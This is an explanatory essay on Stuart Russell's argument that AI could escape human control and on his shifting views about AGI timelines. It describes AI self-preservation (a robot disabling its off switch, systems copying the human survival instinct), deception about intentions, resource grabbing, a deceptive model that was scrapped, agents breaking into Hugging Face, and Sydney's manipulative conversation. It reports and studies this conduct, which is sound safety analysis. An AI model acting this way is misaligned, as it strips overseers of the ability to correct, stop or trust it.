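# Stuart Russell on when AI could become uncontrollable and why the timing is uncertain

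## What does Russell mean by AI becoming uncontrollable?

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that nobody can say when such machines will exist. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to prepare now. Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. It is the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities have used. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

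Russell says the stated goal of AI research has always been artificial general intelligence (AGI). Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, defined AGI as machines that “match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension.” Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, are the basis of today's chatbots and of agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In 2023 Russell considered LLMs “probably a piece of the AGI puzzle” but not AGI itself.

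The line between AGI and superintelligence is less clear than their definitions suggest. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. Such uneven abilities cannot be ranked on one scale, so there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. On this view, by the time a system reaches AGI and can do everything people can, its speed and memory will almost certainly have put it far ahead of them in many areas.

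Russell worries about the power such a machine would have. The 2022 essay defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The problem of control, as he calls it, is how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. People lose control when they can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems whose actions matter to them. This can happen without malice on either side. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago and whose future now depends on what people allow.

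### Turing's warning and Russell's change of mind

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, raised the worry that people could lose control of machines in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Russell has quoted the lecture in the 2019 book, the 2022 essay and the Senate testimony. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip “our feeble powers,” and that at some stage “we should have to expect the machines to take control.” He did not say when machine thinking would start. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he said that even if people could turn off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

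For a long time Russell did not treat any of this as urgent. The first edition of the textbook (1994 by his recollection, 1995 according to *Human Compatible*) closed with a section titled “What If We Do Succeed?” In a January 2026 interview, he said that when he wrote it, systems that posed any risk seemed very far away, and he assumed researchers would find ways to prevent the risks, with real guarantees, once they became apparent.

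During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, Russell had time to think about where the field was heading. He concluded that it had no real roadmap to AGI, but he could see how one might emerge. Around 2011, deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, had begun to produce dramatic advances in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. By 2013, Russell writes, he was convinced that the control question was possibly the most important one facing humanity, though he did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

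He tried the idea out that November on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including an asteroid strike, a cure for aging and a visit from a superior alien civilization, and picked superintelligent AI. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had said they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. In a later talk, the aliens send their notice by email and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. He also used the joke in his Senate testimony, with the aliens arriving in fifty years. These figures are part of the thought experiment, not Russell's estimate for AGI.

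### How a fixed objective leads to a machine that resists

Russell traces the danger to the way engineers define success. They consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app. Russell calls this the standard model. It works well in laboratories and board games, where the objective is easy to state and the machine can do little beyond pursuing it.

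In the wider world, people leave out things they care about when they specify an objective. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food, his drink and his family. Russell's general version, which the research group AI Impacts reproduces, is that a system optimizing over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables.

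To see why the values become extreme, suppose a machine has 100 hours of labor to divide between gold and food, and its objective counts only gold. Every hour of farming takes an hour away from mining, so the best plan is 100 hours of mining and no food. A clumsy optimizer might choose 70 hours of mining and 30 of farming, which would produce enough food to prevent starvation. A better one would choose 100 hours of mining, so improving the machine makes the result worse. Russell's qualifier “often” is important because the machine would have no reason to cut food production if food and gold did not compete for the same hours.

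Russell uses a self-driving car to show how engineers might repair an incomplete objective by adding what was missing. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 180 miles per hour. If engineers add the speed limit, it brakes and accelerates as hard as it can, swerving through traffic. With enough additions it drives roughly like a skilled human, and engineers can find most of the omissions in simulators and road tests. They would have no simulator for a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world, and Russell says there would be “no do-overs.”

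For Russell, a machine that does damage becomes uncontrollable when it also keeps people from stopping it. His example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch becomes part of the task. It needs no survival instinct or consciousness to do this, which is Russell's reply to Turing's idea of cutting the power. By the same reasoning, a machine would seek money and computing power, because they help with almost any task, and would hide a plan that people would stop if they understood it. The 2023 testimony describes machines acting to preempt interference, acquire resources and, if necessary, deceive people about their intentions.

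Some reviewers of the book did not accept that a machine could be so intelligent and yet so obtuse. In one of Russell's scenarios, a machine restores the acidity of the oceans with a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, struggled to see any intelligence in it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. Their objection depends on whether a machine that understands what people want would also be motivated to provide it. The robot in the coffee example is not, because it understands its owner perfectly well and uses that knowledge to protect the errand. The reviewers' objection is stronger against a machine that misunderstands its instructions than against one that understands them and pursues something else.

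Instead of giving machines a fixed objective, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behavior. Suppose such a machine calculates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. If it acts without letting the owner stop it, the average value is 0. If it leaves the off switch alone, and the owner can tell good plans from bad and stops only the bad ones, the average is +5. A machine that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and loses value on average if the owner might press it by mistake.

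Russell still reasoned this way in an October 2026 interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He said “I think it's about time” when discussing OpenAI's decision to scrap a model after tests showed that it was deceptive. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he also called machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal and regretted using the term “alignment” for the problem in 2014.

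Russell's usual example from ordinary life is social media. Recommendation algorithms are designed to maximize clicks, and he argues that they do so by making users more predictable, which tends to mean more extreme. In the book he states this as fact and links it to the resurgence of fascism. In the testimony he is more careful, saying that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest the effect, but that the platforms' secrecy has prevented the large experiments that could test it. The example illustrates the Midas half of the argument reasonably well, but we can learn little from it about resistance, because these algorithms do not know in any meaningful sense that humans exist.

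### What language models add

Russell told the Senate that people do not know what objectives they have given an LLM. He considers LLMs worse in this respect than chess programs, whose objectives people know. An LLM learns by imitating human writing, and people write with goals, such as selling a product, winning an office or persuading someone to marry them. Russell expects a system that imitates the writing to acquire those goals too, as “modes” that something in a conversation can activate, much as a multilingual model has modes for different languages. The goals need not be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a grave threat and another that it is a hoax.

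Russell's example is "Sydney," an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose and went on for pages about why he should leave his wife. Roose tried and failed to change the subject to garden rakes. One conversation is weak evidence for a hidden goal, because a system that was only continuing a romantic scene plausibly would produce much the same text. Russell's wording reflects some of this doubt. He wrote in his testimony that LLMs "may" absorb human goals, but said "probably" in the spoken version, *AI Regulation*.

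This also changes Russell's earlier argument. In the 2022 essay he insisted that people would put the dangerous objectives into AI themselves. A year later he thought that LLMs might be forming their own. By November 2026 he had extended this to self-preservation. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports a talk in New Delhi in which he said that the instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat. The coffee robot protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee, and would have no reason to afterward. A machine that had copied the human fear of death might resist at any time, whatever its task.

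### Three dates

Discussions of when AI becomes dangerous often confuse three dates. One is the arrival of AGI, which is the subject of most timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Another is when an AI system could first defeat people's efforts to stop it. The third is when people could no longer reverse course, even if they all agreed that they should.

Russell ties escape from human control to AGI because outmaneuvering people takes broad ability. In his 2022 essay, he argues that human power over the world and other species comes from intelligence, and that people intend to build machines with more of it, so they will have to keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. A machine that matches people in every relevant dimension can foresee an off switch and work out who might press it, whereas a narrow program cannot plan around a switch it knows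 nothing about. The machine would not need a body, since AI systems in 2023 could already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people to do things for them.

AGI could arrive without any system escaping human control if researchers solved the problem of control first. A system could also escape before AGI arrives, since “every relevant dimension” is a demanding standard. A system that was very good at hacking and persuasion might escape while still failing at much else.

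The point of no return is harder to locate. It could follow escape almost at once if machines begin to design better machines in a runaway process, which Russell, following the mathematician I. J. Good, calls an intelligence explosion. Russell writes that such an explosion would leave no time to solve the control problem, though he grants that nobody can prove it must occur. The point of no return could also come slowly and without any escape. The 2022 essay describes humanity handing the running of its civilization to machines and gradually becoming too enfeebled to take it back.

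Headlines blur these distinctions further. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), published on November 26, said in its summary that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had “already crossed the line.” If an agent breaks its rules and its owners then find it and shut it down, it has escaped supervision temporarily. That is serious, but it is not the permanent loss of control that concerns Russell, and it does not show that AGI has arrived.

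Russell told the Senate in 2023 that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, or how to tell which precursor systems would lead to such a threat if developers took them further. Even an exact date for AGI would therefore not settle when AI could escape human control. Russell also did not think anyone could predict exactly when AGI would arrive, because he thought it depended on conceptual breakthroughs in how to build intelligence and was unlikely to come from scaling alone, meaning larger models with more data and computing power.

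## Why did Russell say the date cannot be predicted?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that people often ask him when superintelligent AI will arrive and that he usually refuses to answer. One reason is that experts have made wrong predictions before. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Some predicted that no program would beat the world's best Go players until 2097, if ever, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017.

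Russell also doesn't expect AI to overtake humans at a single moment that could be dated. He expects superhuman systems for biomedical research or corporate planning well before a general superintelligence exists, and he thinks they will pose many of the same problems. His main reason for not predicting a date is that superintelligence depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. He quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," and that the Einsteins had to come first. McCarthy estimated that this would take five to 500 years.

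### Why faster computers are not enough

Russell rejected forecasts of AI based on the fairly steady growth in computing power. Futurists have charted when computers will overtake an insect's brain, a mouse's, a human's and finally all human brains together, but he called these charts meaningless because a bad algorithm on a faster computer just produces the wrong answer sooner. He estimated that the Summit supercomputer already had more raw power than a human brain, and said nobody knew how to make a machine really intelligent "even if it were the size of the universe." He also imagined AI's leading experts working as one team, with unlimited resources, to build a human-level system from all their best ideas. He expected the system to fail in the real world because it would not understand what was going on or what people wanted.

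Russell thought computers were probably already powerful enough for superintelligence, but faster hardware still matters in his account because it shortens experiments. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he called the relationship between hardware and AI research a "chicken and egg thing." Around 2010 to 2012, a type of neural network for recognizing images showed great promise even though it took weeks to train, and engineers then developed hardware to speed up the training.

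The book contains one exception to Russell's claim that software was holding AI back. He writes that a large quantum computer might let researchers get past some of the barriers by brute force, without waiting for conceptual advances. If computing power could replace new ideas there, it might do so elsewhere. His claim was therefore a judgment about how far the algorithms of 2019 could go, and more computing power could in principle prove it wrong.

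### What machines could not do in 2019

Russell lists four missing abilities, starting with language and common sense. A fourth-grade test asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer, a machine has to parse the question and know that people wear the skates and that the surface is under the skaters, not the spectators. People get most of this knowledge by reading, but reading itself requires knowledge. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that read the web from 2010 to 2018, was an attempt to solve this problem. It collected over 120 million beliefs but was confident in only 3 percent of them. Its misreadings produced false beliefs, which led to more misreadings, and it relied on people to remove errors such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

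Machines also could not build up concepts and theories over time. When the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes in 2015, physicists recognized the signal because they had centuries of concepts to draw on, from mass and force to general relativity. Russell argues that no program could have done this from raw data alone. It would have to work out, for example, that baseball games help predict traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not gravitational waves. Machines also learned slowly. In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell said that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture, whereas machines needed thousands or millions of examples of a visual concept.

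Russell considered the discovery of useful high-level actions the most important step toward human-level AI. By his count, doing a PhD takes about a trillion elementary actions, such as the motor command for a single keystroke. People plan instead with high-level actions, such as buying a plane ticket, which their language and culture supply. In 2019 algorithms could plan this way if programmers supplied the high-level actions, but could not invent them. Engineers could train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but in doing so they in effect told it what standing up was. Russell wanted a robot that starts out knowing only that it can send currents to its motors, and discovers that standing up is useful for walking or for seeing over a wall.

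The last ability is managing one's own thinking. AlphaGo performs millions or billions of computations per move and has to choose which ones are worth doing. That choice is manageable because the computations are all of the same kind. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, probably did no more than a few thousand per move, but they were of many kinds. He could divide the board into smaller contests, set a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves. Nobody knew how to organize such varied thinking in a machine, and Russell thought that real-world decisions, which can involve billions of steps, would require it.

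Once researchers had solved these four problems, Russell wrote, there might be more, "but not very many more." The four differ in what solving them might take. On language, he suspected that there might be no single breakthrough, and that hand-coded knowledge and better handling of uncertainty could get the learning process going. On high-level actions, he thought an advance could come at any moment if someone combined existing ideas in the right way. He mentioned a 2018 DeepMind paper on the video game Quake III, whose system supposedly represented events at several time scales. He was not completely sure what this meant, but he suspected that it was not the whole answer. If Russell could not be sure how much of a problem on his own list a published paper had solved, it is hard to count the breakthroughs that remain.

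### The estimates Russell gave anyway

At a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos in 2015, Russell predicted when superintelligent AI would arrive, which he usually refuses to do. The meeting's rules prohibited attributing remarks to participants, and he added that his answer was strictly off the record. He said that, barring catastrophes, the technology would probably arrive in the lifetime of his children, who were still quite young and would probably live longer than many of the people at the meeting. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks under a headline saying that "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race within a generation. A generation is usually about 25 or 30 years, but Russell had meant a long human lifetime. By his account, he was predicting when the technology would arrive, not that it would overrun anyone.

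In the book, Russell puts this at "say, eighty years," or roughly 2100. He calls that considerably more conservative than the typical researcher's view, since surveys suggested that most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. The comparison is loose because his figure was for superintelligence, but he sees little gap between the two, so his date was still decades later than that of most colleagues.

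Russell told Danny Fortson of *The Times* of London that superintelligent machines would arrive "in my kid's lifetime," which Fortson took to mean 70 or 80 years. Russell added that he was probably wrong and that he expected them to arrive gradually, through steady advances. In a *Daily Telegraph* interview, reprinted by Gulf News as *Will AI rule the world*, he said that at least half a dozen significant steps remained but that it could happen "overnight." He also mentioned that other serious researchers gave it only five years. The gradual and overnight accounts are compatible if he meant that each breakthrough could be sudden but the whole series would take decades.

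Russell's other figures suggest a shorter wait than the book's eighty years, which the book does not derive from its list of missing abilities. He told Aventine that AI's history already contained perhaps a dozen or 20 conceptual breakthroughs, and that another five or ten might be enough. That is one breakthrough every three to five years over the roughly 65 years since 1956. At the same pace, the remaining ones would take between about 16 and 54 years. This range fits the surveys better than it fits Russell's own estimate, but he did not make this calculation, and the last breakthroughs may be harder than the earlier ones.

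### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's main example of an idea whose timing nobody could have predicted comes from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine." The next day, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. In Russell's telling, the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than twenty-four hours.

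Rutherford's denial was narrower than this suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version in which he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge." He was referring to experiments by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who fired protons at lithium. Each collision with a nucleus released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit one that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes *The Times* report, in which Rutherford made this point about the average energy yield. He was right about protons, but nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, and James Chadwick had identified the neutron at Rutherford's own laboratory only a year earlier. In the version Russell told Aventine, a journalist asks Rutherford about the next 25 or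 30 years and Rutherford basically says no, but neither of the versions quoted above contains such a forecast.

Some physicists had not ruled out atomic energy. Badash and colleagues describe four decades of debate about it among eminent scientists. During the First World War, the chemist Frederick Soddy, once Rutherford's collaborator, wrote that people did "not yet" know how to release this energy at will. In 1922, the physicist Francis Aston thought that its release might become the greatest achievement of the human race. Both were right about the outcome but didn't know how to achieve it. Their examples support Russell's point about timing better than Rutherford's does, because they show that people can foresee a technology without being able to predict when it will arrive.

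In a 2011 paper that Backreaction quotes, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. This fits Rutherford's public remark in 1916 that he hoped nobody would succeed until people had learned to live in peace. But he also told an old friend that he slept soundly at night and that, if such a thing were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet." He had little reason to mislead a friend, though he seems to have said this well before anyone had found the neutron. Badash and colleagues attribute the moonshine remark to irritation at wild speculation, which seems at least as likely. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford didn't make a failed forecast, but his public reassurance was just as unreliable.

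Szilard also solved less on his walk than Russell suggests. A chain reaction needs a material whose nuclei release enough neutrons to keep it going, and Szilard did not yet know of one. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained the result as nuclear fission (Europhysics News, 2011). The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945.

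The later part of this history supports Russell's argument more strongly. According to Badash and colleagues, fission came as a shock even after decades of discussion. Scientists quickly saw that it might release atomic energy, but nuclear physicists in 1939 still thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. It took only six years, so even after the breakthrough they had badly overestimated how much time was left.

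### How often do sudden jumps happen?

Russell mostly uses the story to show that confident denials are unsafe, and one example is enough for that. He was answering people who ruled out superhuman AI, including a Stanford-based panel whose 2016 report called a race of superhuman robots probably not even possible. He concludes, and repeats in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), that people should not protect themselves by betting against human ingenuity. But the example cannot show that sudden arrival is likely, because Russell picked it for its ending, and experts have also dismissed many ideas that went nowhere.

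Counts of many technologies are more useful here. Grace (2020) reported that AI Impacts had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more than a century of progress at the earlier pace. Five more each added between ten and a hundred years' worth. In an extreme case, nuclear weapons raised explosive power per kilogram by about 7,000 years of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, though they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%).

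Abrupt jumps are therefore a minority of cases, but not extremely rare. The 24% figure is not an estimate of the chance of a jump in AI, however. AI Impacts (2015) warns that it did not choose its trends at random, so it cannot rigorously estimate how often such jumps happen. Knowing that a technology jumped at some point in its history also gives us little basis for estimating the chance of a jump in a particular decade.

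### One breakthrough or several

Russell did not expect AI to follow the Szilard story closely, because he thought superintelligence needed several ideas like Szilard's. That made him "fairly confident that we have some breathing space." If it needed only one, he wrote, it could arrive quite suddenly and people would probably be unprepared.

A simple calculation, which is not Russell's, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose one breakthrough is missing and it arrives at random, with the same chance every year and an average wait of 80 years. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is 1 − e^(−20/80), or about 22%. Now suppose four are missing, each can come only after the one before, and each takes 20 years on average. The average total is still 80 years, but the chance that all four arrive within 20 years is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 2%, because four would have to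 arrive in a period that brings one on average.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| What is missing | Chance of having it all within 20 years |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough, average wait 80 years | 22% |
| Four in sequence, 20 years each | 2% |
| Four in sequence, 10 years each | 14% |
| Four that researchers can pursue at the same time, 20 years each | 16% |
| Two in sequence, 20 years each | 26% |

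Each assumption behind the 2% is open to doubt. Russell thought that language might need no single breakthrough and that high-level actions might need only a new combination of existing ideas, so the true number of breakthroughs needed could have been closer to two. He also wrote that many research groups were already working on high-level actions, and nothing in his list requires researchers to solve the problems one at a time. Progress could be faster than assumed, since physicists went from the neutron to the chain reaction, fission and a working reactor in about ten years. But the number of breakthroughs could instead be too low, in which case the breathing space would be longer.

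Needing several breakthroughs would also give people some warning. If only one is missing, people learn nothing by waiting, and after fifty uneventful years the chance that it arrives in the next twenty is still 22%. If four must come in sequence, people might notice the first three. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias that objects to preparing so early, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that people will slowly learn more about advanced AI and will know a lot more a decade before it arrives. That would require people to recognize each breakthrough when it came, which Russell found difficult with the Quake III paper. The warning might also be short. In the example with four breakthroughs averaging 20 years each, once the third has arrived, there is a 39% chance that the last will follow within ten years.

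## How have Russell's statements about timing changed since 2019?

Since *Human Compatible* came out, Russell has mostly cited other people's dates in his testimony and interviews. In a World Economic Forum video transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he gave the median estimate as around 2045 and called himself "a little more on the conservative side." He thought the problem was harder than people believed and would need several Einsteins. The video is probably the World Economic Forum (2022) interview, published in June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His answer implies a date after 2045, which is compatible with the book's rough date of 2100, though "a little more" suggests a date closer to 2045.

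### The Senate testimony of July 2023

A year later, Russell told the Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year felt that AGI was much closer than they had thought. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would not be surprised if something like AGI arrived within a decade, or by about 2033. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had once expected AGI to take 30 to 50 years or longer, but now said five to 20, or between 2028 and 2043. Russell also quoted an unnamed researcher who said AGI was "possible from now onwards."

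These estimates are weaker evidence than you might expect from their number, because they come from researchers Russell happened to speak to, not a survey sample, and those researchers were probably all reacting to the same few language models.

Russell himself gave no date. He thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves, and he mentioned reports that companies were running out of high-quality text to train on. He said that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed and named three:

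- a design that necessarily gives an AI system a consistent internal model of the world, instead of only predicting text
- a truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery
- a way for AI systems to plan and manage their activity over long periods

Russell's 2019 list already included cumulative learning and long-range planning. He no longer listed language separately, since LLMs now wrote fluently, and instead asked whether anything coherent lay behind the words. He also described the gap differently, saying that researchers already had core ideas in all three areas, mostly from outside deep learning, but had not combined them and still lacked key pieces. Combining existing ideas could take less time than waiting for a breakthrough like Szilard's, but Russell did not draw that conclusion. He said it was very difficult to predict when anyone would find the missing pieces.

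Other people at the hearing did give timeframes, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He expected truly autonomous systems later, but perhaps not much later. On superhuman AI, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and suggested a couple of years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. Russell, who spoke next, agreed that nobody had solved the problem yet and discussed safety standards for nuclear reactors, without accepting or correcting Blumenthal's estimate.

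Russell had described spending three years negotiating with a social media platform for access to its data, only for the company to back out. When Senator Amy Klobuchar remarked that there were not really three years to spare on AI, he replied, "No, we don't." He was agreeing about how soon governments should act, not forecasting when AGI would arrive.

### What he left out in December 2023

That December, Russell (2023) wrote a shorter text for a Senate forum, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. He again reported that every researcher he had spoken to thought AGI was closer. He also quoted Hassabis again on how soon AGI might come, but dropped the part of the July quotation that said planning, reasoning and memory were still missing. He left out Hinton's estimate, the story about Rutherford, his own doubts about scaling and the three missing breakthroughs. He added that some researchers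 thought AGI already existed in rudimentary form.

Russell had probably not moved toward the shorter timelines by December, though the December text alone suggests he had. In it, he wrote that claims of imminent AGI were hard to evaluate and referred readers to the July testimony for details. He most likely cut the argument about scaling to save space, since he was making it again two years later.

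### Did Russell say 2030?

In December 2025 Russell appeared on The Diary Of A CEO podcast, in the episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The full title calls 2030 a possible point of no return, and the description advertises an explanation of how AGI could replace humans by that year. The host read Russell a list of predictions for AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it before 2030, and Hassabis between 2030 and 2035. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said around five years, Elon Musk said the 2020s, and Amodei expected something close to AGI in 2026 or 2027. Russell answered, "I actually think it'll take longer."

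The 2030 date fits the executives' predictions, not Russell's reply. A summary published with the transcript describes him as warning of extinction-level risks within five to ten years, which is also hard to reconcile with that reply. When the host asked him earlier whether AGI would arrive in the coming decades, Russell called this "virtually certain" unless something like a nuclear war intervened or people chose not to build it. That is more confident than his 2015 remark that superintelligence would probably arrive in his children's lifetime, but hardly more precise about the timing.

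As in 2019, he expected a longer wait because he thought people did not understand how to build AGI. He thought the world already had far more computing power than AGI needs, perhaps a thousand times more. He estimated that companies would spend a trillion dollars on AGI in the following year, about 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. McCarthy had joked that AI needed 0.3 of a Manhattan Project and 1.7 Einsteins. By that measure, the industry had more than 150 times the money it needed but still lacked the necessary insights.

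Russell and the executives may disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Russell told the host that managing a body is a good part of human intelligence, so an AGI system should be able to operate robots successfully. Someone whose definition covers only work done at a computer could reasonably expect AGI years earlier without being more optimistic about the research.

### A 25 percent chance of what?

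In a January 2026 interview with a German newspaper, Russell said his gut feeling was that there was about a 25 percent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the AI investment bubble burst. He gave a 75 percent chance that the bubble would burst first, because companies could not earn enough from AI at its current level to justify their spending.

He was estimating which of two events would come first, so the figure contains no date. A simple model, which is not Russell's, shows how little it says about timing. Suppose that the breakthroughs and the crash each arrive at random, at a constant rate. If the breakthroughs come first a quarter of the time, the crash must have three times their rate, so the average wait for the breakthroughs is three times as long as the average wait for the crash. The 25 percent is then compatible with very different timelines:

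| Average wait for the crash | Average wait for the breakthroughs | Chance of the breakthroughs within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 15 years | 49% |
| 10 years | 30 years | 28% |

The model also assumes that research would continue at the same pace after a crash. If the money disappeared, research would probably slow down and the real waits would be longer. The crash and the breakthroughs are also not independent, since Russell expected the bubble to burst because the breakthroughs would not come in time.

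The estimate implies that he took the near future more seriously than before. If a single breakthrough arrives at random after an average of 80 years, the chance of it coming within five years is only about 6 percent, and much lower if several must come in sequence. If Russell expected the bubble to last no more than five years, he was giving at least a 25 percent chance over the same period. But he could have raised the odds of an early arrival and still thought that AGI would more likely than not take decades, especially if a crash set the field back, so the 25 percent is hard to describe as a shorter timeline. It also concerns AGI, whereas the 80 years in the book were for superintelligence.

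In the same interview he said that large reasoning models, which combine a language model with older methods for working through many possible reasoning steps, were closer to AGI than language models alone. He thought they were probably still not enough and that the field needed other ideas, but he declined to say what these were when the interviewer asked. Nobody can therefore check later whether the field has found them, as anyone could check whether machines had acquired the missing abilities he listed in 2019 and 2023.

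### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 Russell talked less about when AGI would arrive and more about whether people were running out of time to prepare for it. In February he was at an AI summit in India. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Indian government had mostly chosen not to regulate AI.

Russell explained his concern about time most clearly in a podcast. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, by *Noema* magazine's editor, Gardels, discussed the podcast in July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Russell described a "loss-of-control transition," after which people would no longer have a say in what happens. A less visible transition comes earlier, when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control. He said most people he talks to think this earlier point has already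 passed.

Suppose AI will reach the dangerous level in 15 years, but solving the problem of control will take 20. The earlier point has already passed, even though nobody will lose control for another 15 years. People could still undo this by delaying dangerous AI by more than five years or by solving the control problem more than five years sooner. Someone can therefore believe that this point has passed without thinking that AGI is close or that the outcome is settled. Russell was also reporting what others thought, as he had with the researchers in 2023.

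Gardels went further and wrote that, in Russell's view, AI had now crossed the threshold scientists had long feared. Russell's quoted words do not support this. He said that "we could talk about" such a transition and described what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens," as if it still lay ahead.

In October he spoke about deceptive models, and in November about AI systems that absorb the human instinct for survival. Both remarks were about how machines behave rather than when AGI will arrive.

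### What happened to the three missing pieces

AI has moved quickly since Russell listed the missing pieces in 2023, and planning over long periods has improved the most. At the Senate hearing, Amodei said that programs like Auto-GPT, which tried to turn chatbots into agents, were not particularly effective yet. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is still far short of Russell's 2019 example, a PhD, which takes about 1,250 working days if it lasts five years. But to finish a day-long task, a system has to break the work into parts, notice mistakes and change its plan, which is much of what he said was missing.

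In 2023, Russell used addition as his example of a simple task that LLMs failed at. They had been trained on millions of sums and many hundreds of explanations of how to add, but still could not add long numbers correctly. He also pointed out that an LLM processes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder question. The two weaknesses are connected because a model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. Adding 1 to 4,999, for example, changes the first digit to 5 because a carry passes through every column. Longer numbers can need more steps than the model's layers allow.

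A reasoning model can write out the columns from right to left before giving the answer, and an agent can run a calculator program. Neither is limited to one pass through the layers. Russell recognized the change, and according to Gardels he said that large reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits." He had predicted the kind of advance that was needed, since these models combine LLMs with ideas from elsewhere in AI. But that advance took only a few years, so needing new ideas did not mean a long wait in this case.

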